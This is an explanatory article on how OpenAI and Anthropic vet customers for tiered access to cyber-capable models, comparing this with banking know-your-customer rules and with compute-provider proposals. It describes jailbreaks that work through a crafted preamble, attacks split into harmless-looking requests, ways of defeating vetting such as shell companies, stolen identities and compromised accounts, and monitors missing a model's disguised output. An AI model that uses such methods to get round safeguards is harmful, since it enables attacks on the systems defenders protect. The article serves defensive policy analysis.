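# Identity verification and customer vetting as gates on cyber-capable AI models

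## Why developers check who uses their strongest cyber models

Identity verification and customer vetting are checks that AI developers run on people and organisations that request access to their strongest hacking-capable models. Identity verification confirms that applicants are who they say they are, usually through an identity document, a selfie, an entry in a business register or control of a web domain. In customer vetting, the developer judges whether a verified applicant has a legitimate need for the capability and will not abuse it. Both resemble the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that governments first required of banks, which must establish who a client is and whether the client's business is plausible.

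During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built customer checks into a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted customers either a stronger cyber model or the ordinary model with fewer blocks on security work. Both companies now divide their programmes into access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted work. The checks can admit an applicant who intends harm (a false acceptance) or turn away a legitimate one (a false rejection), such as a researcher who works alone and has no company affiliation. Developers accept both risks because the obvious alternative, judging each request by its wording, works badly in cybersecurity.

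### One request, several possible askers

Suppose a software maker releases a fix for a flaw in its remote-access product, and the next morning someone asks a model to write a working exploit for that flaw. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the machine's owner never allowed, such as running commands on it. A hospital's security team might ask for one because it can't install the fix before the weekend and wants to test whether its firewall rule stops the attack. A tester hired to break into the hospital's network might want the same program to prove that the danger is real. An extortion gang might want it to attack hospitals that haven't installed the fix. All three could send the same request, and the same exploit would work for each of them.

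This kind of security work is dual-use because defenders and attackers use the same skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a model that can find a weakness helps whoever gets to it first, whether a defender who patches it or an attacker who exploits it. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to responsible patching or a break-in. The user may not own the code, despite calling it "my code".

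Users can explain why they want help, but they can easily make up the explanation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models with two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage, collect files that probably hold passwords, and then erase the logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other, so an attacker facing such a model needs only to write a better preamble.

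Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, conclude that developers should ignore a request's stated purpose and grade its technical content. Their scheme weighs five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. In one of their examples, checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit, the model is doing the main technical work. If the user then tells it to find live targets and run the exploit against them, the attack is close to complete.

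Grading by content works well at the two ends of that scale but badly for the hospital's request, because an exploit for a known flaw has real value for both defense and offense. A developer that grades only by content cannot give the exploit to the security team without also giving it to the gang. Linder and colleagues also concede that an attacker can split an operation into many small requests, each of which looks minor. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic described in 2025, as a case in which the pieces added up to something serious.

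The text of a request lacks information about who is asking, so developers have sought that information separately. By April 2026, OpenAI held that access decisions should depend on who is using the tool, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*.

### What the safeguards do, and what approval changes

A developer's safeguards consist of trained refusals and classifiers. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and they can stop an exchange that the model would have continued. As a softer option, developers can pass a flagged request to a weaker model, so that the customer still gets an answer, but from a model without the dangerous skill.

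OpenAI layers these defences because each one misses some abuse. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release in September 2026. It lists trained refusals, classifiers and a later stage of offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live exchange. Some of the classifiers work on activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, so they do not depend on the text alone. On OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted by people or programs to get round a refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one attempt in twelve for the other layers to catch.

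Anthropic's models on general sale block most cyber work, the company states in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so the hospital's tester is refused by default and has to apply for access. Customers approved under this trusted-access programme get what Anthropic calls reduced blocking classifiers. Approval opens high-risk dual-use work, which includes exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Cycode, a security vendor that has joined the programme. Customers cannot use the self-serve application to unlock prohibited uses, which include ransomware development and mass data theft, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

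OpenAI has also loosened restrictions in the model itself. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with further training for defensive work, is less restricted on tasks such as vulnerability research. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered it to the highest tier after some partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. Approved users still may not create malware or test systems without permission. Conversely, Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk than from ordinary customers.

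The strength of the safeguards thus depends partly on the account, which makes an approved account valuable to an attacker.

Developers could avoid most of that exposure by choosing a few partners by hand, as Anthropic did at first. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back from general release, and in June it announced about 150 more. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers were likely to need such tools, too many for any company to know personally. In the same announcement, Anthropic ruled out opening the model to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had robust enough safeguards. Developers therefore compromise by asking customers to apply and checking the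 applicants.

### What the models can do now

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one belonged to a fictional research company, had strong security controls and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. In April, AISI had only just reported the first model to finish its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, on a network that had taken five months to design, build and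 secure. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the conditions favoured the attacker in some respects: no security staff were watching, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show abilities that those safeguards withhold from the public. A customer wrongly approved by a developer's vetting could gain some of those abilities, depending on the access tier.

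A developer can vet customers only for models whose access it controls. OpenAI expected other providers to offer many cyber-capable models, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

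### Four questions behind one approval

The word "verified" can stand for very different findings. A developer that wants to know whom it is dealing with has four things to find out:

- Is this person real?
- Is the organisation real?
- Is the purpose legitimate and authorised?
- Is the approved person the one now at the keyboard?

An identity document and a selfie help show whether a person is real, and a business register or company domain helps do the same for an organisation. Purpose is harder to verify because no document settles it. Even a true job title doesn't show that the work is authorised. A penetration tester, who attacks systems to expose their weaknesses, works legitimately only with the system owner's consent. A developer can check the person, the organisation and the stated purpose when a customer applies, but the person using the model can change at any time afterwards.

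Attackers have a way round each of these checks.

| Way in | Question it defeats | Why the customer still looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Is this person real? | The document is genuine, but its owner knows nothing of the application |
| Shell company | Is the organisation real? | The company is on the register, though it does little or no business and may hide its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it |
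| False purpose | Is the purpose legitimate and authorised? | The name and the employer are true and the description of the work is a lie |
| Insider | Is the purpose legitimate and authorised? | The employer's purpose was honest, and an employee with approved access now pursues another |
| Compromised account | Is the approved person at the keyboard? | Everything on file is true of the customer, but someone else holds the account, key or session |

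Better identity checks don't stop insiders, because an insider is the approved employee of a real organisation, whose purpose changed only after the checks were done. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by using a stolen identity for the head of a shell company.

Verifying who opened an account may tell a developer almost nothing about who is using it. OpenAI's organisation verification, which appeared in April 2025, required a government-issued identity document and allowed each document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. This ties an account to a real person's document and makes it slower to open accounts in bulk. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out in IT Brew's article *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* that the check covered organisations, not individual users. Checking identity documents also would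 not catch an attack Litan described, in which criminals get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential.

Later programmes ask for more. Anthropic requires details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of the security work, and an attestation from the applicant that certain security controls are in place. It is also tightening sign-in for customers on the Defense Access tier, who must adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who holds it, so giving keys up makes it harder for a stranger to act as the customer. Stricter sign-in does not show whether the applicant described the security work truthfully, so somebody would have to check that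 separately.

### From organisation checks to access tiers

The checks grew from a single identity document to tiered programmes in about eighteen months.

- **April 2025:** OpenAI introduces organisation verification for developers who reach its models through its programming interface.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex and promises $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.
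- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing early in the month. It then brings in the Cyber Verification Program with Claude Opus 4.7, a step that Helton (2026) describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. On 14 April OpenAI adds tiers to its own programme, which it is widening to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams.
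- **2 June 2026:** Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.
- **10 August 2026:** OpenAI expands Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The expansion brings Blue and Red tiers and a new model for approved users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.
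- **1 September 2026:** OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to which it gives that rating. It plans to offer advanced security work to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue customers afterwards.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic replaces the single level of access described in its *Cyber Verification Program* help article with three tiers, and lets qualifying security professionals apply for Claude Mythos 5.1.

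## What the access programmes require of applicants

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask applicants who they are, which organisation they work for and what they want the model to do, and both ask for more as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. OpenAI has published its contract terms and set-up steps but says fairly little about what evidence it needs to approve an applicant, while Anthropic publicly lists the evidence it requires item by item, so applicants can work out in advance roughly what access they will get. Both companies can check some answers against a document or a public register but have to take others on the applicant's word, and an attacker can lie much more easily in the answers that nobody can check.

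### OpenAI's application form and contract

OpenAI's first check, organisation verification, relied on a single identity document. Trusted Access for Cyber added questions about the applicant's work. The form for businesses covers the organisation, the person submitting the form, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the intended professional use. The applicant then goes through a short verification step, in which OpenAI checks an identity document and basic facts about the company. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that it uses them alongside its other cyber safeguards.

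Applicants must also accept a contract in which they warrant that every answer is true and promise to tell OpenAI in writing if an answer stops being true. A false answer is a material breach. The customer may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and may give access only to its own staff who need it. It is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys, and it must report suspected misuse immediately. If a use that breaks these terms leads a third party to bring a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, and the liability limit in OpenAI's ordinary contract does not apply. The only customers exempt from covering this cost are government bodies that the law bars from promising to do so.

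A bank that signs these terms has good reason to watch its staff and its access keys, since one employee's misuse could damage its finances and reputation. A shell company has no assets or reputation to lose, so the same terms hardly deter whoever controls it. OpenAI has to rely on the identity check, the company check and its own reading of the stated purpose to stop such an applicant.

The programme's first named members did little to test those checks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 early participants, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which are so well known that OpenAI would not need a business register to confirm they exist. OpenAI also gave credits for using its models to some much smaller firms, including the vulnerability researchers Calif and Trail of Bits, and said it was looking for more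 teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws.

OpenAI adds narrower terms for approved government users. Their work must support an approved government mission, a government environment, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. A contractor can use the access within that scope, but not for its own corporate security or to develop commercial products. The terms also rule out offensive operations, so an intelligence agency may not use this access to break into a foreign network.

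### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Since 10 August 2026, OpenAI has run the programme in two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen requests but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Red gives access to separate models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and to perform better on specialised tasks, such as developing exploit chains.

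OpenAI measured the difference with requests about exploit chains, bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and similar work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers could reach only through Red, completed 95.0%. In August, then, a customer wrongly approved for Red could have got a model to comply with nearly all such requests, while wrongful approval for Blue would have added almost nothing. The figures count how often a model complied, not how good its answers were. An attacker could still get some use out of Blue, because it is also meant for finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware.

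Honest customers do benefit from Blue. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thought Blue fixed the problem that had kept responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from using frontier models during an incident there.

OpenAI has released several stronger models since August, and it does not open all of them to Blue customers on the same terms. OpenAI now sets these conditions for reduced refusals:

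| Approval the customer holds | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | The Blue models, plus Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red and a separate approval for the model | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue customers can use Astra only with its standard safeguards, though OpenAI is working to change that. An organisation that has passed the Red review must get a further approval from OpenAI to use a model introduced on 5 November 2026, and must connect from an internet address on an approved list. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

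Individuals, businesses and governments apply through separate routes. OpenAI states that individuals must be at least 18 and need a paid plan and a hardware security key before they can begin identity verification. People in some regions cannot apply. A business applies once for both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI requires an administrator at the business to approve and submit the application. This makes it harder for an ordinary employee to enrol a company without its knowledge, but it does not stop a shell company, because its administrator is part of the deception.

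The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but OpenAI's current steps for individuals lead to Blue, and its later descriptions of Red refer to organisations. Most businesses should also start with Blue, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and need separate approval to move up to Red.

OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It does not explain why a verification failed, and it warns that support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks. Some applicants get another attempt. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for an attacker to learn which part of a false story failed, but it also means that an honest applicant doesn't know what to correct.

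Many organisations hire outside firms for security work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, NCC Group and other partners that may use Blue or Red on work for clients. The partner keeps access to the model, agrees the limits of each job with the client and reviews the findings. OpenAI therefore vets the partner directly and relies on it to notice if a client has no right to the systems it wants tested.

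### Project Glasswing and the programme that followed it

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation added in June also had to meet security requirements before getting access. This selection largely settles why members want access, because a company whose software runs in hospitals and power stations around the world has an obvious reason to look for flaws in it, and nobody could pass as such a company with just a registration certificate.

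The US government has also influenced who gets access. It suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. By August, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing with US government partners, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

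Until October, an organisation outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program but would get fewer blocks only on the Opus and Sonnet models. The three tiers that Anthropic introduced on 6 October all include Mythos models as well. Anthropic sets them out as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
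| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Main evidence | Verified identity or business, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's standing | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
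| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

OpenAI reserves some models for its upper tier, whereas Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies what it blocks by tier. An individual on a paid plan who passes the Defense Access checks can therefore use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity. The remaining safeguards have to stop that person from using it for red-team work, so wrongly admitting someone to the lowest tier matters more if somebody finds a way round those safeguards.

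In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but few serious attackers will disclose their intent.

The seat limits cap how many people can get access through one approval. In Red Team and Specialized Access, a customer may add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator of its account uses a seat. If a Claude Console customer goes over the limit, it loses special access in all of its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

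Customers who buy Claude through Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services must still apply to Anthropic, which asks them to prove they control the cloud account and then decides whether to approve them. OpenAI also decides whether to approve customers who come through Amazon. Anthropic restricts access through Amazon Bedrock for now because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. The programme also normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic evidently imposes both requirements so that it can keep monitoring customers after approving them.

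### What counts as evidence

For Defense Access, individuals present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can compare the documents with a face or a register, but the evidence of purpose is a description the applicant writes. Someone using a stolen identity would have to get past the document and selfie checks, while someone using their real identity would mainly need a plausible description to hide a false purpose.

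Anthropic asks for much more at Red Team Access, and the list depends on the kind of applicant. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them, must supply four things:

- proof that the company has a serious security programme, such as the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate from a recognised security audit, or a paid bug bounty programme (one that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months
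- the name of the testing team, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- certified testers, public evidence of the team's work, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts blacked out

A government red team provides the same, except for proof of a security programme. Operators of critical infrastructure must also provide their listing in a registry for their sector.

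A firm that sells security testing can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to assign CVE numbers (the public identifiers for software flaws), or a recent credit for finding a flaw that has a CVE number. A smaller firm with none of these must have a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

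Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules make it harder to pass off a fake company, because its owners would have to get it onto lists that other people maintain. The items vary in what they prove. An accreditation means that an outside body has examined how the firm works. A CVE credit indicates that the firm found a real flaw and that somebody reported it, which is good evidence of skill and one responsible act, but weak evidence of what the firm will do with a more powerful tool.

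The weakest item on the list is probably the confirmation that every test is authorised. Anthropic asks an in-house team to confirm that it has permission, but not to submit the permissions themselves. Collecting them in advance would be awkward because a team that applies in December can't know which systems it will test in March. Anthropic is therefore trusting the team's future conduct based on the team's record and its employer's standing.

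Anthropic warns that matching a description on the list doesn't guarantee approval. An earlier version of its guidance gives some of the grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's main business is defensive and whether it can confirm who the organisation is and what it does. It also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems more open to that group, as *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organisations among the programme's users. An honest contractor serving such customers could plausibly get different decisions from the two companies.

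Specialized Access has the strictest review. Anthropic examines every application in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids or interbank transfer infrastructure, and must describe the activities they cannot carry out under Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Anthropic says existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models.

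The published rules do not specify what the US government contributes to a Specialized review or whether it can veto an applicant. Its involvement could help detect front companies, since a government may have intelligence about who controls a company even when business registers do not record it. It could also make approval harder for applicants abroad. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and internationally.

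### Work done for clients

A security firm can pass all of these checks and still lack permission to use the model for its paying customers. By default, Anthropic's approval covers internal use, meaning work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal. Security work for a client needs a further approval for each service or product, and a named company officer has to sign off on the application.

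Anthropic decides these cases by how much direct access the client has to the model. In a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and aims to process them in about one week. In early October it was not yet reviewing products of any kind, but it has since begun to accept some defensive ones, provided that customers can't direct the model or see its raw output and that the firm keeps data retention on. It still doesn't accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

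In August, Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm, and that a user who can only receive a patch or a security alert is much less dangerous. So customers of its Claude Enterprise plan can scan their own code with a Mythos model through a product called Claude Security, without direct access to the model. The scan gives them a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a human must approve every patch. Anthropic can serve many more defenders this way than it could vet for direct access, but testers who need an exploit won't get one from Claude Security.

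### Three applicants under Anthropic's rules

Suppose a lone bug bounty hunter, a four-person testing firm and a bank's in-house red team, all honest, apply to Anthropic in December 2026.

The bounty hunter finds flaws in companies' websites and reports them for rewards. She applies as an individual, shows her passport, takes a selfie and describes her work. If Anthropic approves her application, she gets Defense Access, probably within a few days. Her bounty research counts as internal use, so she does not need a second approval. She can use the model to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. This restriction is awkward because a bounty hunter often has to build a working demonstration before a company will believe her. As long as she applies as an individual, even ten years of published discoveries would not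 get her a higher tier.

The testing firm registered eight months ago and has no public credits. Suppose it also has no accreditation or FIRST membership. It must then meet every condition for smaller firms. Its website describes its services, two of its testers hold certifications and a client has agreed to act as a reference, but its registration is four months too recent for it to get Red Team Access. If its business verification succeeds, the firm will get Defense Access while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application.

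Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but this won't help the firm unless it earns a credit or an accreditation in the meantime. Until then, it can't use the programme for the work it sells, because penetration testing falls outside Defense Access and any work for clients would also need the separate approval. The one-year rule is presumably meant to stop people from setting up a company in order to apply. It also stops honest new firms, and it would not stop someone who had bought or registered a shell company long before applying, although they would still need the certified testers and the client evidence.

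The bank has a much easier time. It can point to the cybersecurity section of its annual report, name its red team's leader and size, confirm that a senior official approves each test, and list its testers' certifications. If it counts as critical infrastructure, it adds its listing in the sector registry. It also has to attest to stricter security controls, including background checks on staff. It should then qualify for Red Team Access, with up to 75 users. The decision depends on proof of an established security programme, and the bank already had most of that proof on file.

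Some of the bank's testers may work on the systems that move money between banks, and the bank could apply for Specialized Access for up to 25 of them. It would have to explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing, then wait for a review with no target date. If the bank hired an outside firm to do the testing instead, Anthropic would expect that firm to apply. If it hired the four-person firm, that firm could not yet use the model for the job.

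Anthropic gains no safety by limiting the first two applicants' access, since all three applicants are honest. But it cannot tell them apart from dishonest applicants with similar files, so it gives less access to people with short records. Attackers with stolen documents tend to have short records, as do many people who work alone or have just started a business.

### Enrolment, waiting times and refusals

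OpenAI says that by 3 September 2026, thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. A workspace is a shared account, and one company may have several, so the number of separate organisations could be lower. Anthropic says in its announcements that Project Glasswing includes about 200 organisations, but it gives no enrolment total for the Cyber Verification Program on its help pages. Both figures are far below the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need such tools.

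OpenAI has a reason to approve applicants quickly. In the same September announcement, it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access and set a target for defenders to use it within six months, starting with groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Many of these groups have few security staff and may have little public evidence of security work. Requiring a long record would make it hard for OpenAI to distribute the subsidised access, but requiring very little would leave it with less evidence for detecting an impostor who applies in a small utility's name.

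OpenAI says the identity check may be quick, but final access depends on a broader review, for which it gives no target time. Anthropic at first aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. It later replaced that with the separate targets for each tier, and says Red Team reviews are taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Two days for Defense Access is probably long enough to match a document to a face and a company to a register, but it leaves little time to check whether the applicant's description of the work is true.

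Neither OpenAI's September announcement nor Anthropic's help pages state how many applicants the company has refused or how many approvals it has withdrawn. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether 2,000 approvals came from a careful review that turned away thousands of doubtful applicants or a light one that turned away hardly anyone.

OpenAI has disclosed one failure in its verification process, which it calls a technical issue. After correcting it, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules. Its notice doesn't include the number of accounts or the cause, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault let in people who should have failed verification.

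The published rules are good evidence of how the two companies designed their checks, and applicants can use them to prepare. They do not show how well reviewers carry out the checks, such as whether anyone phones the client who gave a reference or reads a redacted test report closely enough to spot an invented one. An outsider would need refusal figures, or the results of trials with false applicants, to judge that. The design could also change at short notice, because both companies wrote their own rules and reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion.

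## Proposals to make customer checks a rule

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own customer checks and could loosen or drop them at any time. Several researchers and officials have proposed making such checks compulsory or at least standard practice, but they disagree about who should carry them out. Some would assign them to the cloud companies that rent out the computers developers use to train models. Others would leave them to the developers, who control access to the finished model. Both groups borrow from banking, where the law has long required similar checks.

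### What banks do

Before an American bank opens an account, it has to identify the customer by collecting and verifying a name, address and identification number. For most companies, it also has to find out who the beneficial owners are. Then, in a step bankers call customer due diligence, it works out what normal use of the account should look like. If a bakery's account suddenly starts receiving large transfers from abroad, the bank should notice and ask why. Some customers, such as foreign politicians, carry more risk from the start. For them the bank does enhanced due diligence, which means asking where the money came from and watching the account more closely.

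An AI developer could treat a firm of eight penetration testers in much the same way. It would identify the firm by checking the director's passport and the company's registration. A bank would usually also want to know who owns the company, whereas Anthropic's Defense Access asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number.

For due diligence on a penetration-testing firm, the developer would record how many testers will use the model, what kind of systems they test and roughly how much work they do. Identification can't reveal a stolen key, so the developer needs this record of normal use to catch a compromised account. If the account starts probing forty unrelated hospitals at three in the morning, either the firm lied or somebody has stolen its key. Because the firm wants exploits, the developer would also do enhanced due diligence, asking for certifications, a client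 contract and the name of whoever approves each test. Anthropic's Red Team Access already resembles this process.

The comparison with banks is weaker in two respects. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, while a developer sees only text and may not know whose system is involved if the user doesn't name the target. Banks also all have similar legal duties, so a criminal whom one bank turns away will meet comparable checks at the next, whereas a hacker whom OpenAI turns away can look for a developer with looser checks. A law could fix this second weakness, at least among the developers it covers.

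### Checks by cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could rent them instead.

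Under the proposed scheme, the cloud company would estimate how many operations a customer's work requires. It can do this without reading the customer's data, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. It would check the identity of customers above a threshold set high enough to affect only developers of frontier models. The company would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched high-risk profiles supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting its work among them.

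Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to build its own capacity. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they rented, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when Joe Biden left office a year later. Donald Trump then revoked the executive order behind the training reports, but the identity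 checks rested on an order he had signed in January 2021. A bill in the US Congress in December 2024 also covered cloud computing, in a section on oversight of frontier models and chips, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Even a perfect version of these rules would miss most people who want to misuse a cyber model, because they don't need to train one. Someone who sends requests to Astra or Mythos doesn't rent chips. The cloud company's customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, and the cloud company has no particular reason to know who uses their services. Egan and Heim say that computing used to run finished models is outside the scope of their proposal, though they think it might become a tool for later policy.

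A computing threshold designed to catch training runs would miss an attack that uses an already trained model, because the attack needs far less computing. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. An attack that used ten million tokens on a model with a trillion active parameters would therefore take roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One bill in Congress counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five million times as many, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such a threshold would also miss somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few rented chips. The 2024 rule would at least have identified that person if they were foreign and rented from an American company, but it would not have required the company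 to ask what they were doing.

### Checks by model developers

The developer can more easily check someone who only queries a model, since it issues the account and can see the requests. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety proposed restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users as one defence against misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the same year by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also supported know-your-customer checks. Both papers recommended these measures as good practice but did not specify how a check on a user would affect the model's answers.

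*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that would sort a model's output into risk categories, then check whether the user has the verification each category requires. If a hospital's security tester asked for an exploit, the system would classify the answer as exploit development and release it only if the tester's account was cleared for that category. It would refuse the same request from an unverified user. It would also refuse to help the tester with a dangerous pathogen, because that would require a different verification.

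This is safe only if the sorting works well. Many developers use a separate monitor that is smaller than the model and may not be able to interpret an answer that the model disguises. The paper proposes avoiding this gap with gradient routing, a training method that steers particular kinds of knowledge into chosen parts of the network, so that the classification draws on the model itself. Even if this works, the system can only check whether a verification exists, so it will release the exploit to an impostor whom a developer has verified by mistake.

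### Differential access

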